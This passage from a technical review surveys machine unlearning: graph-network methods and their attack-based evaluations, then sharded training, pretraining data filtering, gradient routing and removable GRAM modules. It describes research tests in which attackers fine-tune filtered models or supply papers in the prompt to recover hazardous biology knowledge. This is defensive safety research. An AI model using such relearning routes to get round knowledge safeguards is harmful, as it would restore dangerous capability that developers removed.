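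Influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving out certain examples, had already provided a guarantee for linear models trained on independent examples. Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022), in *Certified Graph Unlearning*, extended the guarantee to graphs, using a simplified GCN (SGC) without nonlinear steps. An SGC averages features over the neighbourhood and then fits a linear classifier to the averages. If $D$ is the original dataset, $D'$ the dataset after deletion and $w^*$ the trained weights, the update is

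$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \nabla L(w^*, D) - \nabla L(w^*, D'),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian on $D'$. With independent examples, $\Delta$ is essentially the gradient of the deleted example. On a graph it also includes the change in every neighbour's loss. *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024) notes that the method reduces to the earlier one when there are no edges.

Retraining would find weights where the gradient on $D'$ is zero. Chien and colleagues bound the gradient that remains at the unlearned weights $w^-$, and they add random noise to the training objective to hide the remaining difference from the retrained weights. This gives a guarantee similar to differential privacy, but only for linear networks.

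*GIF* (2023) makes the same correction for ordinary graph networks, without a guarantee. If $F$ is a set of deleted nodes and $N_k(F)$ the set of remaining nodes within $k$ steps of them, the new weights are

$$\theta' \approx \theta_o + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\Big[\sum_{v\in F}\nabla\ell_v(G) + \sum_{v\in N_k(F)}\big(\nabla\ell_v(G) - \nabla\ell_v(G\setminus F)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_v(G)$ is the loss at node $v$ when the network uses graph $G$. The first sum is the influence function for images. The second replaces each neighbour's old gradient with its new one. For a deleted edge, only the second sum remains.

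The one-weight model from the discussion of image methods shows the size of the correction. Its weight was 5, the average of ten numbers, and the request was to remove the number 14. Suppose two of the other numbers are averages that included the deleted node, and each falls by 2 without it. The true new weight is then $(50 - 14 - 4)/9 \approx 3.6$, but the image formula still gives 4.1. Including the second sum changes the bracket to $-9 - 4 = -13$ and the estimate to $5 - 13/10 = 3.7$.

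Influence estimates are less reliable for deep networks. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) derives a version for these networks that also accounts for how an edge edit changes the nodes' representations.

### GNNDelete: two conditions on a deleted edge

Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues (2023), in *GNNDelete*, leave the network's weights frozen and add a small trainable function after each layer. The function changes only the representations of nodes near the deleted edge. It has to meet two conditions. Under deleted edge consistency, the two nodes that the edge joined should look like a pair of nodes picked at random. Under neighbourhood influence, the other nodes nearby should keep their old representations. Each layer minimises

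$$\lambda L_{\mathrm{DEC}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\mathrm{NI}},$$

where both losses are mean squared differences from these targets.

This method resembles the incompetent-teacher method for images, but it takes its random target from other node pairs in the same graph and aims to preserve the deleted edge's neighbourhood.

Cheng and colleagues deleted 2.5% of the edges of DBLP, another citation network, and varied $\lambda$. They measured how well the model predicts new edges and how well it tells deleted edges from the remaining ones. In both columns, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

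| Model | Predicting test edges | Telling deleted from remaining edges |
|---|---|---|
| GNNDelete, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.964 | 0.492 |
| GNNDelete, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.934 | 0.748 |
| GNNDelete, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.858 | 0.757 |
| Retrained reference | 0.964 | 0.506 |

The GNNDelete paper treats a high score in the last column as success and concludes that its method does better than retraining. I read a high score as a failure. The retrained network can't tell deleted edges from the others, because a deleted citation is as plausible as one that stayed, so a network that can tell them apart reveals which edges somebody wanted to hide. The setting closest to the retrained network is $\lambda = 0$, which only trains the network to stay as it was.

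*Unlink to Unlearn* (2024) also finds that GNNDelete forgets too much, since it disturbs the predictions for retained edges more than retraining does. It instead proposes leaving the weights unchanged and dropping the edge from message passing. This is a sensible baseline, but it cannot remove anything the weights have learned from the edge. GNNDelete doesn't change the original weights either, so anyone who has them can remove the added functions and recover the original network.

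### Accuracy, agreement and attacks

Fan, Ai and colleagues tested 16 graph methods on 37 datasets. To test node deletion, they removed 10% of the nodes and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On Cora, GraphEraser scored 81.1%, GIF 81.8%, certified graph unlearning 86.4% and GNNDelete 74.8%. A later method, SGU, scored highest at 89.3%. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, GNNDelete ran out of memory and certified graph unlearning ran out of time.

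The ranking changed when the task was to predict edges after some had been deleted. GIF and GNNDelete both scored about 84% on Cora, measured here by the area under the ROC curve (guessing gives 50%). GraphEraser scored only 67%, because its partition had cut many of the edges it needed. Fan, Ai and colleagues also planted false edges between nodes of different classes, then used the methods to remove them. Partition methods, influence methods and GNNDelete improved edge prediction, but the other trained methods made it worse.

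Membership inference attacks on deleted nodes scored between 0.45 and 0.55 against most methods, close to guessing. They scored above 0.6 against certified graph unlearning, despite its guarantee, and above 0.9 against Projector, which moves the weights of a linear network into a subspace.

None of this shows how close the methods came to retraining. In *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?*, Jain, Kalvani and colleagues (2026) measured that directly, as the share of test nodes that the unlearned and retrained networks label the same way. They also ran an attack that tries to reconstruct deleted edges from the network's outputs, where a score of 0.5 again means guessing. The table shows results after deleting 10% of the nodes. MEGU is another method that trains the network to balance forgetting against accuracy.

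| Method | Accuracy, Cora | Agreement with retrained, Cora | Edge reconstruction, Cora | Time, Cora | Time, ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 88% | 100% | not reported | 0.65 s | 9.9 s |
| GraphEraser | 85% | 88% | 0.54 | 22.9 s | 116 s |
| GIF | 88% | 93% | 0.53 | 0.39 s | 4.8 s |
| GNNDelete | 76% | 79% | 0.78 | 0.60 s | out of memory |
| MEGU | 89% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.61 s | 20.5 s |

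GIF did well here, with high agreement in about half the time retraining takes. GNNDelete's added functions apparently leave a trace that the attack can use, and on other datasets the attack scored up to 0.95. On Cora, GraphEraser took 35 times as long as retraining, although Chen and colleagues had found it 4 times as fast. They timed single deletions, whereas deleting 10% of the nodes normally removes some from every shard, so every shard's model needs retraining. Jain and colleagues also count partitioning time.

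The agreement scores would be more informative alongside the original network's score. Retraining lowered accuracy on Cora by only one point, so a network that had forgotten nothing would probably also agree with the retrained network on most papers. When Jain and colleagues deleted 80% of the training nodes, the retrained network's accuracy fell below 20%, while the accuracy of GIF and MEGU hardly changed. Jain and colleagues take this as a possible sign of unfaithful forgetting. It may be, but random guessing among seven fields would give about 14%, and such a steep fall makes me wonder whether the retraining itself went wrong.

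Membership inference is no better as a standard when researchers treat 0.5 as the ideal score for every network. In *GraphToxin* (2025), retrained networks scored higher than approximate methods on an attack based on how much a node's predictions change after deletion. A method that barely changes the network would do well on this test, and some approximate methods that passed it still let an attacker reconstruct the deleted part of the graph. Projector, by contrast, had a high membership score, but it agreed with its own retrained version on 98–100% of test nodes in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Its score may therefore come from the linear network it requires, in which case retraining wouldn't lower it.

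### SCRUB, SSD and SalUn on deleted edges

In *Lethe*, D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) tested nine general unlearning methods on graph networks, although Cheng and colleagues had written that no existing method was applicable to them. Most of the nine were developed for image classifiers. The deleted edges were the 5% that lay on the most message-passing routes. The table shows results for two graphs of products that people buy together, Photos and Computers. Link stealing is an attack that uses the model's predictions to infer whether two nodes were connected, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

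| Method | Accuracy, Photos | Accuracy, Computers | Link stealing, Photos | Link stealing, Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GCN | 90.8% | 79.9% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Retrained reference | 90.3% | 81.6% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.8% | 79.1% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent | 80.6% | 76.3% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Incompetent teacher | 90.8% | 82.0% | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| SCRUB | 85.4% | 47.9% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
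| SSD | 90.8% | 80.3% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| SalUn | 89.7% | 83.8% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| GNNDelete | 34.6% | 37.9% | 0.53 | 0.83 |

SSD, SalUn and the incompetent teacher kept the network accurate, but SCRUB severely reduced its accuracy on the Computers dataset. SCRUB had already proved sensitive to its settings on images, and D'Angelo and colleagues tuned only the learning rate of the general methods. GNNDelete, which was designed for graphs, did worse than all of them.

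Good accuracy is weak evidence of unlearning here. D'Angelo and colleagues deleted half the edges and retrained, and accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points because the node features alone identified most labels. They prefer the link-stealing attack because it separates the methods more clearly. But on the Photos dataset, the original network, with nothing unlearned, matches the retrained network better than any of the image methods does, so a wide spread between methods isn't evidence that the attack measures forgetting.

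D'Angelo and colleagues regard 0.5 as the ideal score for link stealing, but hiding a connection is a different goal from removing data. On ogbn-arxiv, link stealing scored 0.83 against the network retrained without the deleted citations. Retraining doesn't hide these connections because two papers on the same subject get similar predictions whether or not one cites the other.

The results also depend on which edges are deleted. Under a different attack, which estimates how strongly one node influences another, edges on few message-passing routes were much more exposed than central ones. On four of five datasets, the attack scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on these edges for every method. An isolated edge leaves a local trace, while many other routes can carry the same information as a central edge. Tests that delete random edges average over both kinds.

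The certified methods were slower than retraining on most of the datasets when removing 5% of the edges. Their guarantee also didn't consistently protect against these attacks, because it limits the distance from the retrained weights, not what an attacker can infer from the outputs.

### Between images and language

| | Image classifier | Graph network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between examples | Not part of the loss | Listed as edges | Mostly unlisted |
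| Forget set | Complete in most tests | Complete for a named node or edge | Usually incomplete |
| Retraining | 43 minutes for a ResNet-18 | 1 to 97 seconds in Jain and colleagues' tests | Rarely affordable |
| Output | One of 10 to 100 labels | Usually one of 2 to 47 labels | A long sequence of tokens |

Graph models are a useful intermediate case because their training examples depend on each other, as a language model's do, but they lack most of the other obstacles to unlearning in language models. GIF's high agreement with retraining suggests that developers can handle this dependence when they have a list of the connections. A language model's training data has no such list. *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?* supplies some of the missing connections by taking facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and testing language models with questions that combine several of them. However,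 the graph describes how the facts are related in the world, which may differ from how the model connects them.

Gradient ascent can also ruin a graph network, which produces no token sequence. In *CUNO* (2026), gradient ascent had the highest forgetting score, 0.92, when 20% of the data was deleted, but the network's utility was only 0.20. Cheng and colleagues found that the method reduced edge prediction on DBLP to 0.56, not far above guessing. A language model's long output may make this collapse worse, but it can't be the only cause.

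Researchers have since applied negative preference optimisation, the gentler loss developed for language models, to graphs. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that it works well for deleting edges that strongly influence the network but needs changes for random deletions, which are more common. The adapted method first estimates each edge's influence from gradients.

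The retraining times in the table come from research datasets, and a company's social network could be far larger. Retraining took 97 seconds on Reddit, the largest graph in Jain and colleagues' comparison, with 233,000 nodes and 115 million edges. Of the nine methods they tried there, seven ran out of memory or time and only one, ETR, was faster than retraining. So graph researchers can compare unlearning with a retrained model mainly on graphs where retraining is already practical. Those graphs are still useful for experiments. A researcher could train the same model on the same nodes with none, some or all of their edges, and measure how the gap between each image method's results and those of retraining changes as the examples become more dependent on each other.

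## Training a model so that knowledge can be removed later

Most of the methods described so far start from a model whose developers did not plan for deletion. GraphEraser is an exception. It adapts sharded training, which came from work on image classifiers. Developers of language models can leave sensitive text out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from that text to weights they can delete.

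### SISA: one model per shard

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. As in GraphEraser, the developer trains one model on each of $S$ shards of the data and, to remove an example, retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Unlike GraphEraser, SISA splits the data at random. A new picture gets the label with the most votes among the models.

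SISA also divides each shard into $R$ slices. The developer trains the shard's model on the first slice, saves a copy, adds the second slice, trains further, saves again, and so on. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before adding that example's slice and retrains from there.

This is exact unlearning, because the deleted example never influenced the other models.

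Suppose a developer splits CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures into 20 shards of 2,500. Deleting one picture then means retraining on 2,499 pictures instead of 49,999. Dividing each shard into $R$ slices reduces the average computation for retraining to a fraction $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$ of that needed to train the whole shard. With 50 slices, this is 67%, equivalent to training on about 1,680 pictures, or about a thirtieth of the computation needed to retrain on the full dataset.

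The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. Without slices, the expected number of pictures to retrain on after $K$ simultaneous requests is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)-K,$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set. In the example, this comes to about 32,000 pictures for 20 requests and 47,600 for 60, which is nearly full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards. Class forgetting gains almost nothing, since a random split puts about 25 of the 500 rockets in every shard.

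When only one shard is affected, the speedup in practice is close to the number of shards. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026), which is about electrical transformers, reports that retraining was 2.01 times as fast with two shards and 3.97 times as fast with four.

Accuracy is a bigger problem, because each model trains on so little data. When Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on shopping records and on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the share of images with the correct label among the top five guesses fell by 19 points. Starting every model from a network pre-trained on ImageNet reduced the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 4 points with ten shards, but SISA then can't delete anything from the pre-training data.

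### Why shards don't suit language models

Sharding can work on text. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 to 200 shards lowered accuracy only from 80.7% to 78.6% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Training one of the five shard models took a fifth of a second, so these were very small models with an easy task.

Voting works for such labels, but 20 language models could give the same correct answer in 20 wordings. The software can average their probabilities for the next token instead, but this requires running every model for every token. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) calculates how much computation SISA needs when a developer uses it for fine-tuning. With $n$ shards, a deletion requires on average half of one small training run, but each answer takes $n$ times as much computation.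 If a model answers millions of questions between deletion requests, the extra computation for those answers outweighs the savings on retraining.

The saved copies of the model also require storage. Twenty shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 copies, which would take up about 14 terabytes for a model with seven billion weights stored at two bytes each.

The models also can't learn from each other's data. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) gives this loss of "synergistic information between training samples" as a reason the combined model gets worse with more shards. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, so 100 billion tokens are enough for one model with five billion weights, but each of 20 equal shards is enough for only 250 million. Each of the 20 small models would have to learn grammar and common facts separately, and none could connect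 a fact in one shard with a fact in another. A well-known fact would also appear in every shard, so deleting it would mean retraining all 20 models.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can leave that material out of the training data. The model then needs no unlearning, and it is the reference that other methods are meant to match.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered the biology covered by WMDP out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had another language model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed every such document, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.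 A weaker version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On hazardous biology questions without answer letters, they did about as well as guessing. But on multiple-choice questions, they scored higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal state when it processes hazardous text. This is another reason to doubt that data removal should aim for 25% on WMDP.

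The filtered models' main advantage was that they resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted substantially. That is more than ten times as much training as the earlier safeguards withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' answers about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run many more, and they expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power.

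Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a prompt that supplied relevant information. The experiments covered one subject and models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text were less robust. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies.

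### Gradient routing

Filters also miss some hazardous documents and flag harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, which means that 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless.

Gradient routing, which dates from 2024, keeps the flagged documents in the training data but controls which weights learn from them. In Shilov and colleagues' version, the developer reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for one subject, such as biology. Training then depends on the label of the text:

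- On biology text, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change. If the gradient is 0.3 for a general weight and 0.5 for a reserved one, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 leaves the first alone and lowers the second by 0.05.
- On text labelled as general, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, every weight takes part and can change.

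After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Handling unlabelled text this way helps with labelling errors. Once the reserved weights have specialised in biology, biology documents that the classifier missed also change mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues call this effect absorption, and they confirmed it by comparing the sizes of the gradients in the two groups of weights. With filtering, a missed document trains the whole model.

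Gradient routing was tested by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. For the same performance on other subjects, it removed more biology than filtering the training data did, but general learning took 6% more computation. Restoring the model's original performance on biology took further training on 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 92 million after gradient routing, and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

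### GRAM: a removable module for each subject

In July 2026, researchers at AE Studio, a software and AI research company, published a successor with collaborators at Anthropic. It is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add extra neurons to the feed-forward part of every layer, with a separate group, or module, for each category of knowledge. The output of that part is

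$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the general part, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Setting $m_i$ to 0 switches module $i$ off. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible models, so a developer could leave virology on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

On virology text, the general part and the virology module make the prediction together. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simple version in which only the module learns from this text. But in the main experiments, the general weights also learned from 30% or 50% of the batches in each category. This setting controls how much of the module's knowledge also ends up in the general weights. In a test on children's stories, letting the general weights learn from all such batches instead of none improved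 performance on the topics to keep, but also on the topics to forget.

Roland and colleagues score a model by how much training an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needs to predict text equally well. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as the ordinary model does at the end of its training, and 0.5 means it predicts as well as the ordinary model does halfway through. The table shows results for a model with 26 million weights, trained on two million stories, with a separate module for each of four topics. MaxEnt is the maximum-entropy unlearning that Yuan and colleagues favoured. The last column gives the score on forgotten topics after a short attempt to retrain the model on them.

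| Method | General stories | Topics to keep | Topics to forget | Forgotten topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM stayed within 0.02 of the filtered models in every column, and MaxEnt's forgetting almost disappeared. A score of zero would be an unreasonable goal, because even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on. Most of what a model must learn to predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories.

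A more realistic test used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had a module and about 40 million tokens. GRAM again came close to five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their training computation. A simpler alternative did too. It trains a filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. However, combining adapters made the model worse, whereas switching on several GRAM modules together did no harm.

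Roland and colleagues then compared GRAM with filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights. Measured against an ordinary model of the same size, removal worked better as size increased. But as Roland and colleagues note in their summary, the larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

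GRAM's relearning test was much weaker than the one in Deep Ignorance. In the 800-million-weight and scaling experiments, the attacker had about half a million tokens from each forgotten subject, compared with 300 million in Deep Ignorance, but could train on them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering did. It is unknown whether it would still do so under a longer attack, when knowledge that leaked into the general weights might matter more.

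Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary and say that Anthropic had not applied it to any production model. They measured only how well the models predict text, not whether the models could answer questions or carry out tasks. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. According to AE Studio (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless mentioned the work in July as a possible way to make models with public weights safer. A developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights.

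### Which obstacles remain

Filtering and GRAM don't use a forgetting loss. They never train the model to make a true sentence less likely, so they avoid the runaway loss of gradient ascent and the search for a substitute answer. GRAM also largely solves the problem of finding the knowledge, because the developer decides where to put it. Both methods act on all text about a subject, so removal should depend less on how a question is worded, although nobody has tested GRAM on reworded questions.

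An incomplete forget set is still a problem, but it now arises before training. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects to forget, compared with 0.85 for filtering, so absorption helped a great deal. But they removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as the chat logs in Hubble that reflected a person's biography without stating it. If it misses every document of one kind, the module may never learn to absorb them. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future research.

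Some subjects may also be impossible to separate. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine overlaps with knowledge of how to make a biological weapon. Storing the shared part in the module means losing it for vaccine work when the module is removed, while storing it in the general weights leaves it available for weapons work. Checking the result is also expensive, because the natural comparison is a model of the same size trained on filtered data. Roland and colleagues trained such models for their experiments, but the developer of a frontier model would be using GRAM precisely to avoid training them.

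The developer must also choose the categories before training starts. With the stories, GRAM still worked with 20 topics, but forgetting weakened somewhat as the number rose. A related method, NULLs, isolates many individual facts, according to Roland and colleagues, though its developers tested it at only one model size. Neither method helps with a request that nobody foresaw. If, after training, a private person asks a company to delete a document about them, what the model learned from it will normally be in the general weights, so switching off a module would not remove it. SISA covers that request, but few developers of language models would accept its drawbacks. Developers who don't use it would have to retrain the model or edit it after training.
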